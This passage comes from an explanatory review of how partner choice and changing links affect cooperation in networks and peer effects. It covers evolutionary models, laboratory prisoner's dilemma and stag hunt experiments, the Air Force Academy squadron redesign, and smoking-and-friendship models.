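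Cooperation did best when people with few contacts interacted early and those with many interacted late. Early meetings matter most because behaviour spreads quickly after the first cooperator appears, and people with few contacts are more likely to interact with those they copy. Reordering the recorded contacts from an office, a school and an exhibition this way lowered the threshold for cooperation. In a hospital, it changed the threshold from negative to positive.

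If everyone has the same number of neighbours in the copying network, the threshold stays close to that number whatever the order, so changing partners neither helps nor hurts.

Meng and colleagues suggest that offices and hospitals could schedule meetings to encourage cooperation. But their calculation starts when a single cooperator appears in a population of defectors. In a real office, some people already cooperate and others may start at any time, so it is unclear which meetings would count as early.

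The worst order was that of a network in which newcomers prefer to link to people who already have many links, because these hubs then interact first. But Sheng, Li and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks*, found that networks that gain both players and links can favour cooperation when the corresponding fixed networks do not.

### What choice adds

None of these outside changes punishes anyone for defecting. Suppose an office has 100 employees, each with four partners, and half of them help. Helping gives each partner b = 3 and takes c = 1 per partner from the helper. If the manager assigns partners at random, each employee has on average two partners who help, so helpers get 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 and shirkers get 6.

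If helpers leave shirkers until three of each helper's four partners are helpers, only one of each shirker's four partners is a helper. Helpers then get 5 and shirkers get 3, although the numbers of links and helpers haven't changed. The shirkers have lost helpers as partners because they shirked, which can't happen when a lottery assigns partners.

When partners can leave, employees who think ahead also have a reason to cooperate, because helping colleagues may persuade them to stay. Under the lottery, these employees have no reason to cooperate unless colleagues respond by changing their own behaviour.

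The speed of change also has different effects under the two mechanisms. In a population without communities, very fast random changes make everyone equally likely to meet everyone else, and defectors always do better. In models of active linking and rewiring, fast changes can protect cooperators because links with defectors end sooner.

Partner choice helps cooperators only if they can recognise defectors and get away from them. Li, Zhou and colleagues also doubt that strategic switching of partners drives most changes in real contacts. Su and colleagues give the example of people who move to another city for reasons unrelated to their generosity.

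### Telling the two apart

Contact records like those above cannot establish whether partner choice matters or only change of partners, because they show who met but not who cooperated, and the studies simulate all the cooperation. Some of the recorded changes may have been choices. If a student avoided a classmate who cheated, the record shows only that they stopped meeting, and the simulation treats this as an event outside the game.

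With data on behaviour as well, one could check whether links to defectors end sooner than links to cooperators. If they end at the same rate, partner choice probably isn't sustaining cooperation. If they end sooner, people may be leaving defectors, but there are other explanations. For example, an employee about to leave the firm may stop helping because the relationships will soon end anyway. It would help to know who ended each link, and whether defectors who lost partners then began to cooperate.

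An experiment could more cleanly separate the effect of choosing partners from the effect of changing them. Members of one group choose their partners, and the experimenter records every change of links. A second group then goes through the same changes, in the same order and at the same times, regardless of how its members behave. If the second group cooperates as much as the first, change is enough without choice. If it cooperates less, the difference measures what choice adds. Comparing the second group with a third, on a fixed network of similar density, would show whether change without choice increases cooperation. Experimenters have used a simpler control, in which they reshuffle the links at random.

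## What experiments with people have found

A modeller chooses the rule that simulated players follow, but people decide for themselves how to play. In most of the experiments below, participants play a prisoner's dilemma for real rewards. As in the models, they choose one action per round and play it with all of their neighbours.

### Fixed networks with hundreds of players

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) had more than 600 high-school students play at the same time on each of two fixed networks. One was a 25 by 25 grid on which each of 625 students had four neighbours. On the other, the number of neighbours varied between students and averaged 3.13. The payoffs for each link were proportional to 7 for each of two cooperators, 10 for a defector who met a cooperator, and 0 otherwise.

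Cooperation started at about 60% and settled at about 35% on both networks, according to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), a reanalysis of the data. If hubs help cooperation, it should have been higher on the uneven network.

Smaller experiments had also found little benefit from network structure. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed groups of 24 people on five kinds of network, from separate cliques to a random network in which everyone had the same number of neighbours. Average contributions to the public good did not differ significantly between the networks. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, people played on a grid with eight neighbours each, and cooperation declined to a low level but did not disappear.

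### When the benefit is large enough

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) suspected that most of these experiments had offered too little benefit for the number of neighbours each player had. The evolutionary rule for fixed networks requires the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) to exceed that number (k). To test their suspicion, they placed people on a ring and linked each of them to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. A cooperator paid 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points.

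In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Everyone had two neighbours, and b/c was 6. In seven sessions, the students kept their places on the ring. In the other six, the computer reshuffled the places before every round, and the students knew this. Cooperation stayed high when places were fixed and declined when they were reshuffled. The difference in the second half of the game had a p-value of 0.039, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

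The second experiment had 1,163 online participants, who played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. The groups differed in each player's number of neighbours, k (two, four or six), and in b/c (2, 4 or 6). Only three of the nine combinations satisfy the rule that b/c must exceed k: two neighbours with a b/c of 4 or 6, and four neighbours with a b/c of 6. In these three, taken together, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. In the other six it kept falling, and it ended no higher when b/c equalled k than when b/c was lower than k. Reshuffling the players also made cooperation fall, even when b/c exceeded k.

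Clusters formed as the theory predicts. When b/c exceeded k, cooperators had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators. When b/c was k or less, there was no significant clustering and defectors earned more.

The results fit the theory slightly less well than they appear to, because the rule b/c > k applies to large populations. Under the exact formula for weak selection, a group of 24 players with four neighbours each needs a b/c above 5.5, and a group of fewer than 20 needs one above 6. Sessions in the online experiment ranged from 15 to 34 people, so some groups with four neighbours and a b/c of 6 may have been below the exact threshold.

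### Why earlier networks had failed

Rand, Nowak and colleagues then went back to the earlier experiments. Traulsen and coworkers had used a b/c of 3 on a grid where each player had four neighbours, and Suri and Watts had used the equivalent of 2.67 with five neighbours. Both ratios were too low, being smaller than the number of neighbours. A more general formula gives the counterpart of b/c for games that do not split neatly into a benefit and a cost. For the payoffs of 7 and 10 above, it is (10 + 7)/(10 − 7), or about 5.67. The grid in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* had the same ratio, which was also too low for eight neighbours.

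In some of the earlier experiments, people also had no information about their neighbours' payoffs, so they could not have copied whoever was earning most.

The rule does not explain the two remaining failures. Kirchkamp and Nagel used a b/c of 5 with four neighbours, but they did not tell participants how the payoffs worked, so people probably tried both actions to find out. In the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, b/c was 5.67, well above the average number of neighbours in both networks (4 and 3.13). Rand, Nowak and colleagues point out that this experiment had only one run on each network, and suggest that high-school students may have experimented more than older participants.

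Random switching matters because a person who defects for no reason can break up a cluster of cooperators. In the online experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 14.1% of the time when b/c was k or less, but 5.1% when it was higher. According to the theory, random switching at a rate of 5.1% raises the required b/c from 4 to 4.99 for people with four neighbours. A somewhat higher rate among the students could therefore have raised the required b/c above 5.67.

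That is a plausible explanation, but Rand, Nowak and colleagues do not give the students' rate of random switching. Although each network had only one run, students at opposite ends of a grid of 625 could hardly have influenced each other, so the grid run contains much more information than a run with a single small group. It remains the best evidence that a high enough b/c doesn't guarantee stable cooperation.

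### Do people copy successful neighbours?

The rule comes from a model in which players copy neighbours who earn more. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues concluded that people do not do this. The students in their experiment ignored their neighbours' earnings and were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round.

Researchers call people who behave this way *moody conditional cooperators*, because their response to others depends on their own last action. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) analyses a population that mixes them with steady cooperators and steady defectors, as was seen in the experiments. Cooperation reached the same level on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. So if people follow this rule, the shape of a fixed network should not affect how much they cooperate.

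Rand, Nowak and colleagues suggest that people on the ring may have cooperated more when b/c exceeded k even if they were not imitating each other. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour makes a profit exactly when b/c exceeds k. With two neighbours and a benefit of 60, for example, cooperating costs 20 points in total, so one cooperating neighbour more than covers it. With four neighbours and a benefit of 20, cooperating costs 40, so a person needs two cooperating neighbours to break even. People who are willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore follow the same rule as imitators.

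Ordinary reciprocity between lasting partners might also explain the rule's success. Rand, Nowak and colleagues reply that people in the earlier experiments also had lasting partners, and cooperation fell anyway. But reciprocity should also work less well with more neighbours and smaller benefits. Someone with four neighbours can't punish one defector without also withholding help from the other three. The rule's success is therefore weak evidence that people imitate, but good evidence that fixed partners can sustain cooperation when the benefits are large.

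### Letting people choose their partners

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, used payoffs at which cooperation should fail on a fixed network. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) describe the design in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*. Online participants played in groups of about 20, starting from a random network with a fifth of all possible links. Cooperating cost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100, so b/c was 2, which was below the average number of neighbours, 3.25. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

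| Condition | What happened to the links after each round | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | Declined |
| Shuffled | The computer rearranged all of them at random | Declined |
| Slow relinking | 10% of pairs came up for review | Declined |
| Quick relinking | 30% of pairs came up for review | Stayed high |

When a pair came up for review, the computer told one of the two, chosen at random, what the other had done in the last round. That person could then cut their link, or create one if they had none, without the other's consent. People mostly cut links with defectors and made links with cooperators, so cooperating brought better partners.

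The comparison helps separate the effect of choosing partners from the effect of changing them. At these payoffs, changing partners without choosing them did not help, but letting players choose did if they could do so often enough. However, the shuffled condition replaced the whole network every round, which changed far more links than players changed by choice and prevented any lasting partnership. A fairer control group would have exactly the quick group's link changes imposed on it.

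### An intermediate rate of change

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) extended this design to nine rates of relinking, from 0% to 100% of pairs per round. They recruited 1,529 people online for 90 networks, ten at each rate, averaging 17 people each. The payoffs, initial share of links and linking rule were the same as before, but every session lasted 15 rounds. About 65% of people cooperated at first.

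Cooperation held up best when 70% of pairs came up for review each round. It declined at 0%, 30% and 100%, although Rand, Arbesman and Christakis had found it to be stable at 30%. Their sessions had an expected length of only five rounds, which may have been too short to reveal a slow decline. If so, some of the stability reported in short experiments could be temporary.

When players had few chances to change their links, they wanted more links and often accepted defectors as partners. They became choosier once they had enough links, but by then cooperators had accumulated links with defectors, and many began to defect too.

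The decline in cooperation at 100% is harder to explain. Shirado and colleagues describe an arms race in which defectors restored links faster than cooperators could cut them. Even when every pair came up for review, a coin toss decided which player controlled the link, so cooperators controlled only about half of their pairings with defectors in any round. Defectors controlled the other half and usually chose to link. But the coin toss was just as even at 70%, so it can't by itself explain why the two rates had different results.

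The opening rounds may have mattered more. At rates of 90% and 100%, the network filled with links in the first round, when people were still accepting almost anyone. At intermediate rates, people had more time to see who cooperated before the network became dense.

The decline in cooperation at very high relinking rates may also depend on letting people create links without the other person's consent. Shirado and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment, in which both people had to agree to a link and cooperation rose steadily with the rate of relinking. If cooperators can refuse defectors, faster relinking gives defectors fewer opportunities to exploit them. The earlier experiment also let the same 108 people play in several sessions, so they may have learned from experience.

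Nishi, Shirado and Christakis (2015), in *Intermediate Levels of Social Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality*, found that faster relinking also increased wealth and reduced inequality, up to a point. Their data came from the same number of networks and people.

Being able to move away from defectors isn't enough to sustain cooperation if people cannot keep defectors out. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) reports an experiment in which letting people move around a grid with empty places had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because those at the edge stopped tolerating the defectors beside them.

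### How cooperation and defection spread

Jordan and colleagues used the data from the experiment with four conditions to study how people react to their neighbours. On the fixed network, both cooperation and defection spread, but defection spread more strongly. A defector's odds of switching to cooperation were about 2.2 times as high if all of their neighbours had just cooperated as if none had. A cooperator's odds of switching to defection were more than ten times as high if all of their neighbours had just defected as if none had.

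When relinking was quick, defection still spread, but defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating in the early rounds whatever their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues think they were trying to attract new partners. In support of this, people who had just gained more links were less influenced by their neighbours when deciding whether to start cooperating. From about round five, when fewer new links were forming, cooperation also began to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

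The evidence that cooperation did not spread in the early rounds is not strong. The estimate of neighbours' influence in those rounds was uncertain and no smaller than the estimate for the fixed network over the whole game. Each session also had only a 41% chance of reaching round five. There is better evidence that neighbours' influence grew over time under quick relinking but not in the other two conditions.

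Cooperators answered defection with defection instead of cutting the link, perhaps because they seldom had the chance to cut it. Only 30% of pairs came up for review each round, and one person in each of those pairs had the choice. A cooperator therefore had about a 15% chance per round of being able to cut any particular link, but could defect in every round.

Shirado and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Cooperators had a 50% chance of switching to defection when 41.7% of their neighbours cooperated, while defectors had a 50% chance of switching to cooperation only when 86% did. If everyone had the same mix of neighbours, these reactions alone would eventually reduce cooperation from 65% to roughly 16%, so partner choice has to counteract a strong tendency towards defection.

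These reactions look more like reciprocity than like copying successful neighbours, but information about payoffs may still affect behaviour. Jordan and colleagues note that in three earlier experiments on fixed networks, defection spread but cooperation did not. Participants could see their neighbours' payoffs, and defectors were earning more. In the data that Jordan and colleagues used, people did not see payoffs, and both cooperation and defection spread. The experiments also differed in their payoffs, so settling the question would require running the same game with and without showing people their neighbours' earnings.

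### When some links cannot change

Few people can replace everyone they deal with. *The strength of dynamic ties* (Harrell, Melamed and Simpson, 2018) therefore compared fixed and changeable networks with networks in which about half of the links were permanent. The 334 participants, students at two American universities, played in 20 groups of 12 to 24. Each group played 12 rounds on each kind of network, with the networks in random order, and people knew which of their links they could change.

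After every third round, participants could drop one changeable link and propose a new one, which formed only if the other person agreed. Cooperating cost 50 and gave the partner 100, as in the earlier experiments, but participants could now cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. In half the groups, participants looking for a new partner could see how often each candidate had cooperated. The table shows cooperation rates in the last three rounds.

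| Links that people could change | Past behaviour hidden | Past behaviour shown |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92% | 98% |
| About half | 86% | 90% |
| None | 70% | 73% |

People cooperated often even on the fixed networks, although b/c was only 2 and they started with more than four neighbours on average. The rule b/c > k does not apply here, because it assumes that a player treats all neighbours alike. In this experiment people could respond to each neighbour separately, so they could punish a defector without hurting anyone else. Their odds of cooperating with a neighbour were about 26 times as high if that neighbour had cooperated in the last round.

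On the mixed networks, people cooperated 88.5% of the time over changeable links and 81.1% of the time over permanent ones. Cooperation over the permanent links was significantly higher than on the fully fixed networks, so people must have changed how they behaved. The rate over changeable links is weaker evidence of this, because dropping defectors raises it even if nobody behaves any better, and people who lost all their links left the game. Neither effect can raise the rate over permanent links, because nobody could drop them.

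Harrell and colleagues considered whether people were nice to permanent partners to build a reputation that would attract new ones. If so, the benefit should have been larger when others could see past behaviour, but it was not. Their preferred explanation is that the habit of cooperating over changeable links carries over to permanent ones. Cooperation increased over both kinds of link after each opportunity to change partners. People whom a partner had just dropped also became more cooperative, with odds of cooperating about 2.8 times those of other people, but this effect was gone a round later. Permanent links might therefore benefit less if people could rarely change partners.

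### How much depends on information and free relinking

In the experiments by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis and by Shirado and colleagues, people always learned what a possible partner had done in the last round, which makes it easy to avoid defectors. Harrell and colleagues' result of 92% with past behaviour hidden suggests that partner choice can work without this information. People in that experiment still knew how their current partners had treated them, and that was enough to decide whom to drop.

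How much reputations add is unclear. Groups that could see past behaviour cooperated more, but the gap was about as large on the fixed networks, where nobody saw this information. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the groups, or from people's experience on the other networks.

To test reputations more directly, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, had 156 people play repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some participants learned only the results of their own games, and others learned the results of every game in the group. The extra information did not increase cooperation. *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that information about others can even reduce cooperation when people have to pay for it and choose their own links.

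Players could change partners for free in all of the main experiments, whereas in life changing partners often means moving house or losing a customer. Harrell and colleagues cite an experiment by Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann (2014) in which charging people to switch partners made them switch less but did not reduce cooperation. That is encouraging, but a small charge in a laboratory does not closely reproduce the difficulty of changing jobs.

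The short sessions are probably a bigger limitation. A dozen rounds, or even 50, take an hour or two, whereas the evolutionary models usually describe what happens after players have updated their behaviour very many times. The discrepancy at the 30% rate of relinking suggests that results can change even between five rounds and 15.

### Stag hunters who choose their links

All the experiments so far used games in which defecting pays more in a single round. Corbae and Duffy (2007), in *Experiments with Network Formation*, studied a stag hunt in eight sessions of 12 students, divided into groups of four. A stag hunter earned 60 cents from a neighbour who also hunted stag and nothing from one who hunted rabbit, while a rabbit hunter earned 35 cents either way. Each player received the average of these payoffs across their neighbours.

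In each group, the computer secretly picked one person who had to hunt rabbit for all five rounds of a game. This created a risk of contagion, since the neighbours of a rabbit hunter may have to switch to rabbit as well. For the first game, the experimenters arranged each group as two pairs, a circle or a complete network. Before each of the next four or eight games, everyone named the people they wanted to link to, and a link formed if two people named each other.

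Corbae and Duffy calculated how people should play if they coordinate on the best equilibrium for each network. Everyone who is free to choose starts with stag. In a pair, a player switches to rabbit if the partner turns out to be a rabbit hunter, and the other pair is unaffected. On the circle, the two neighbours of the forced rabbit hunter would get only 30 cents from stag, so they switch, and the fourth player follows. In the complete network, two of each free player's three neighbours hunt stag, which gives 40 cents, so all three keep hunting stag. Before anyone knows who will have to hunt rabbit, these are the expected earnings from five rounds:

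| Network | Expected earnings per person |
|---|---|
| Two pairs | $2.29 |
| Complete network | $1.94 |
| Circle | $1.79 |

The complete network also gives people a reason to drop links. Suppose Ann drops her link to Cara, and Cara turns out to be the forced rabbit hunter. Ben and Dan still hunt stag, because two of their three neighbours do, and Ann earns 60 cents a round instead of 40. If Ben or Dan is the forced rabbit hunter, Ann earns less than if she had kept the link, but on average she earns more by dropping it.

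The students mostly moved in the predicted direction. Of the 144 networks they formed, 28% consisted of two pairs, compared with 5% if people had named partners at random. No group rebuilt the complete network, and the circle appeared only 1% of the time. All eight groups that had started in pairs were in pairs again by their last game. Groups that had started in a circle or a complete network formed pairs much less often, but two pairs was the only network that any of them kept for more than three games.

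Players had more trouble forming the right network than playing well on it. Those who were free to choose and had at least one link earned 82% to 95% of what they would have earned in the best equilibrium on their network. But half of the networks they formed were not ones the theory predicts. People had to name partners simultaneously without talking, so two people who each wanted only one partner could easily name different people.

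Rabbit is the risk-dominant choice in this game too, so models with rare mistakes usually predict that a fixed population ends up hunting it. But Corbae and Duffy report that when nobody had to hunt rabbit, people nearly always coordinated on stag, whatever the network. The models describe the very long run, so this result does not refute them. For a group of four who play for an hour or two, however, the payoff-dominant equilibrium, in which everyone hunts stag, is the better prediction.

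Past experience with a network also affected play. In the longer sessions, groups that had started in pairs opened with stag 91% of the time, compared with 47% for groups that had started in a complete network. The groups from the complete network kept more links once they were free to choose, so more of their members were directly or indirectly linked to the player forced to hunt rabbit. Corbae and Duffy suspect that this made them wary of hunting stag.

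## Predicting the effect of regrouping people or changing prices

A school that regroups its students, or a government that raises the tax on cigarettes, needs to predict how people will influence one another afterwards. The usual method is to estimate from past data how strongly people respond to their peers, and then calculate the effect of the new groups or prices. This method assumes that links are fixed, or at least that people will choose friends much as they did before.

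### The Air Force squadrons

The US Air Force Academy assigns its new cadets to squadrons, with about 30 in each. The first-years in a squadron live in adjacent rooms, eat and study together, and have little chance to mix with first-years in other squadrons. The academy had long made these assignments at random, so cadets could not choose their peers. All first-years take the same core courses with common exams, which makes their grades comparable.

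Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, used the records of 7,160 cadets from six graduating classes to estimate how squadron-mates affected grades. They predicted each cadet's grades from background and test scores, then divided the cadets into thirds by predicted grade. Cadets in the bottom third did better when more of their squadron-mates had high verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance test. Raising the share of these peers from 28% to 38% would raise bottom-third cadets' grades by an estimated 0.046 points, where the average grade was about 2.8. Cadets in the middle third seemed to gain nothing from such peers.

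Regrouping cadets therefore looked like a way to help the weakest without harming anyone else. The academy's leaders wanted fewer cadets on academic probation and let the researchers test the idea on the 2,705 cadets who entered in 2007 and 2008. Each year, half of the new cadets went to 20 control squadrons, which the academy filled at random as before. A computer program sorted the other half into 20 designed squadrons, giving weak cadets as many peers with high verbal scores as it could. To make room for these peers, the program moved many middle-ability cadets into squadrons of their own.

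The table shows the difference in grade points between designed and control squadrons.

| Cadets, by predicted grades | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The cadets the design was meant to help did worse, by about as much as the researchers had expected them to gain. The loss was small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and just missed significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.055). But Carrell and colleagues put the chance of such a result at only about 1% if their forecast had been right. The middle third did better (p = 0.041).

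Weak cadets in the control squadrons still seemed to benefit from peers with high verbal scores, at least as much as in earlier years, so the old estimates were not simply out of date. The new estimate was less precise because it came from fewer cadets. A forecast based on the control squadrons alone would have predicted a gain of 0.067 for weak cadets.

Carrell and colleagues think the designed squadrons failed because weak and strong cadets kept apart. They later asked cadets to name up to five study partners and five friends from their first year. Among weak cadets, the share of study partners who were also weak was 17.1 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons than in the control squadrons. The designed squadrons that mixed weak and strong cadets also contained more weak ones, so the difference would have been 12.5 points even if everyone had picked partners at random from their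 own squadron. For friends, the difference was 20.1 points, compared with 13.5 under random choice.

### How a larger change can split a group

In *Games on Endogenous Networks*, Sadler and Golub built a model in which a small change in a squadron's membership helps weak cadets and a larger one hurts them. Cadet i has ability bᵢ, chooses effort sᵢ and has dᵢ friends. The payoff is

bᵢsᵢ + α sᵢ Σ sⱼ − ½(1 + dᵢ)sᵢ²,

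where the sum runs over i's friends. This is the linear-quadratic game with one addition, which is that each friend costs a cadet ½sᵢ². Friendship takes time, and time is more costly to someone who works hard.

In the example, α is 1 and each squadron has five cadets, with abilities of 4 (weak), 6 (medium) or 9 (strong). A friend adds sᵢsⱼ to a cadet's payoff and subtracts ½sᵢ² from it, so a cadet wants a friend only if the friend works at least half as hard as they do. A cadet's best effort is the average of their own ability and their friends' efforts.

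| Abilities in the squadron | Who is linked | Effort of weak cadets | Effort of medium cadets | Effort of strong cadets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, 6, 9 | Everyone | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 4, 4, 6, 9, 9 | Everyone | 6 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 | Weak with weak, strong with strong | 4 | – | 9 |

Replacing one medium cadet with a strong one raises the weak cadets' effort from 5.5 to 6, but replacing a second lowers it to 4. A researcher who had seen only the first two squadrons would expect 6.5 after the second replacement, which would be right if everyone stayed linked.

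The medium cadet matters because strong and weak cadets who meet as strangers do not become friends. A strong cadet who works at 9 would gain 9 × 4 = 36 from a weak friend and lose 40.5. But both are willing to befriend a medium cadet. Once the medium cadet is friends with one of each, the strong cadet's effort falls to about 7.6 and the weak cadet's rises to about 5.1. The strong cadet is then willing to befriend the weak one too.

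In the squadron without a medium cadet, a network linking everyone would also be stable, and everyone would be better off in it. Weak cadets would get payoffs of about 106 and strong ones 134, compared with 16 and 121.5 when the two groups are not linked. But cadets who start with no links and add one worthwhile link at a time never reach this network. Sadler and Golub suggest that an academy might do better by organising collaboration between weak and strong cadets.

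### Other explanations for the loss

The model explains how peer effects could be real in the random squadrons and disappear in the designed ones. It also fits the survey's finding that weak cadets sought one another out, but it fits other facts less well.

The squadrons did not split as cleanly as in the example. Sadler and Golub write that weak cadets in the designed squadrons were less likely to have high-ability study partners. But in the survey, the share of their study partners with high verbal scores was 6.4 points higher than in the control squadrons. This difference was not statistically significant, and it would have been 10.3 points if cadets had chosen partners at random. The claim holds better for friends, since weak cadets had a smaller share of friends from the top third.

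In the example, strong cadets work much harder when separated from weak ones, yet the grades of the top third did not change. The middle third changed the most, and Sadler and Golub do not discuss the squadrons where most of them went. In the model, five medium cadets on their own would each choose an effort of 6. This is between their efforts in the two mixed squadrons, so the model gives no clear reason for them to improve.

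In earlier years, chance had also produced some squadrons with few middle-ability cadets, and the model implies that these should have tended to split. Carrell and colleagues defined such squadrons in five ways and checked whether weak cadets did worse in them. Under four of the definitions, weak cadets did slightly better than average, though none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

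Carrell and colleagues say they cannot reject a related explanation, in which middle-ability cadets are important for helping weak ones. The survey gives this some support, since the share of weak cadets' study partners who came from the middle third fell by 21.4 percentage points, twice as much as random choice would imply. If those partners had been the useful ones, weak cadets could have done worse even without avoiding anybody. The earlier squadrons with few middle-ability cadets are also evidence against this explanation.

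The survey is inconclusive because only about a quarter of cadets gave usable answers, and they were recalling friendships from one or two years before. The experiment is strong evidence that the forecast was wrong, but weaker evidence about why. A trial that assigned study partners within the designed squadrons would help explain the error. If weak cadets then benefited, their choice of partners was probably why the forecast was wrong.

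### Cigarette prices and friendships

When cigarettes become more expensive, a teenager who quits may persuade friends to quit or may lose them. *Nash Equilibria on (Un)Stable Networks* (Badev, 2021) estimated a model in which students choose both whether to smoke and whom to befriend. The data cover 1,342 American high-school students from the mid-1990s, of whom 41% smoked. Two students counted as friends only if each named the other.

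In the model, students prefer friends who make the same choice about smoking, and this preference is stronger among smokers. Letting friendships change has two opposing effects on the response to a price rise. More students quit immediately, because they can leave friends who smoke. But each quitter has less influence on others, because their old friends are no longer tied to them.

In a 2020 draft of the paper, Badev simulated increases in the price of a pack of cigarettes, which averaged $1.67. The table shows the predicted fall in the share of students who smoke, in percentage points.

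| Price rise | Friendships can change | Friendships fixed | No data on friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| $1.00 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| $1.60 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

Changes in friendships therefore amplified the effect of the price only slightly. The draft says that the fixed-network model underestimates the response by around 15%, but its figures imply 12% for the smallest price rise and 6% for the largest. An earlier working paper, Badev (2013), *Discrete Games in Endogenous Networks*, gave a bias of 10% to 15% for other policies, such as anti-smoking campaigns. Having no data on friendships caused a much larger error than treating them as fixed.

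These comparisons are between simulations, and nobody observed what would have happened if the students had been unable to change friends. A 95% range for the effect of price includes zero, and that uncertainty probably matters more than the difference of less than one percentage point between the first two columns.

Badev also simulated an information camp that stops everyone who attends from smoking. If 3% of students attend, smoking falls by 2.6 percentage points, twice the 1.3 points that the attendees alone would account for. The rest of the drop occurs because, in the model, some of the attendees' friends also quit instead of ending the friendship. If half of the students attend, the total drop is only 1.3 times what the attendees alone would account for.

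Another simulation moved students between an all-white school, where 32.9% smoked, and an all-black school, where 4.5% did. Swapping half of the students brought both schools to about 17% and reduced smoking overall from 18.7% to 16.9%. A model that kept every friendship fixed could not make this prediction, because the students had no friends in the other school. The evidence is limited, however, because Badev based both schools on students from the only racially balanced school in the sample.

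The same difference helps explain why forecasts that assumed fixed links were so much worse at the Air Force Academy. A price rise leaves students in the same school with their existing friends, and those friendships are a good first guess at the later ones. New cadets arrive as strangers, so there was no network to hold fixed, and the forecast depended on how cadets in an unfamiliar mix would choose their friends.

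### When a fixed network is good enough

A fixed-network model suits links that change slowly or that an employer or school imposes. It needs far less data, because a researcher only has to know who is linked to whom and how they behave. An adaptive model, in which people choose their links, also requires an estimate of what people want from those links.

Models that hold links fixed can also be accurate enough when people are free to change their links. In Badev's simulations, such a model predicted most of the effect of a price rise. In the study of delinquent students by Lee and colleagues, holding links fixed gave nearly the same ranking of whom to remove as letting them change. Even at the Air Force Academy, past estimates failed only when the researchers applied them to a mix of students that had rarely occurred before.

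But assigning people to a group does not link them all to one another. In *Engineering Social Networks*, Einsiedler, Harmon and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned new students at the Technical University of Denmark to classrooms of about 30 and, separately, to social groups of about seven. The researchers used phones to record the students' calls, messages and meetings. Sharing a social group raised the chance that two students formed a link from 9% to 41%, while sharing a classroom raised it only from 8% to 11%.

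The social groups worked mainly by creating triangles of friends. After allowing for this, Einsiedler and colleagues found no clear effect on separate pairs, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one. A model that treats every pair separately can predict about the right number of links but too few triangles. It will then underestimate the benefit of grouping students if they gain from having friends in common.

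### Why links and behaviour are hard to estimate together

Since similar people tend to befriend one another, friends can behave alike without influencing each other. Suppose that 20% of students love parties, and that 60% of these students smoke, compared with 10% of the rest. If students befriend only people within their own group, on average 40% of a smoker's friends smoke, compared with 15% of a non-smoker's friends. A researcher who mistook this difference for influence would wrongly predict that the effect of an anti-smoking campaign would spread through friendships.

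If the data include which students love parties, the researcher can compare students with the same tastes, but the relevant trait is often missing. *Identification and Estimation of Network Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) warns that ignoring similarity on unobserved traits is likely to produce estimates that stay wrong no matter how much data the researcher has.

The error can also be an underestimate. *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data* (2026) uses a survey in which students named their seatmates, whom teachers had chosen, and their study partners, whom they had chosen themselves. The paper uses the teachers' seating plan to separate students' influence on one another from their choice of partners. Methods that ignored this choice tended to underestimate how much students affected one another's exam results. This can happen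 if, for example, struggling students are the most eager to find good partners.

*Improving control over unobservables with network data* (2025) compares students who are friends. If friends tend to have similar ability, this comparison partly controls for unmeasured ability. With this method, parents' involvement appeared to have a larger effect on test scores than in an ordinary regression.

People may also respond differently to the same friends. *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (2026) estimates links and outcomes jointly and allows peer influence to be positive for some people and negative for others. The average effect could be close to zero even in a school where friends strongly affect outcomes.

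Even a researcher who knew everyone's preferences might be unable to predict the outcome, because several outcomes may be stable. Badev gives an example with three students. Suppose that Ann always smokes, Ben never does, and Cara gets a payoff of 1 from smoking. Cara has time for only one friend. A friend who makes the same choice as her adds 2 to her payoff, after subtracting the cost of the friendship, and a friend who makes the other choice lowers it. If Cara smokes and is friends with Ann, she gets 3. If she doesn't smoke and is friends with Ben, she gets 2.

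To move from Ben to Ann, she has to start smoking and change both friendships. If she can change only one friendship at a time, her highest payoff during the move is 1, so she stays with Ben. Both outcomes are therefore stable. Someone who saw her with Ben might wrongly conclude that she dislikes smoking.

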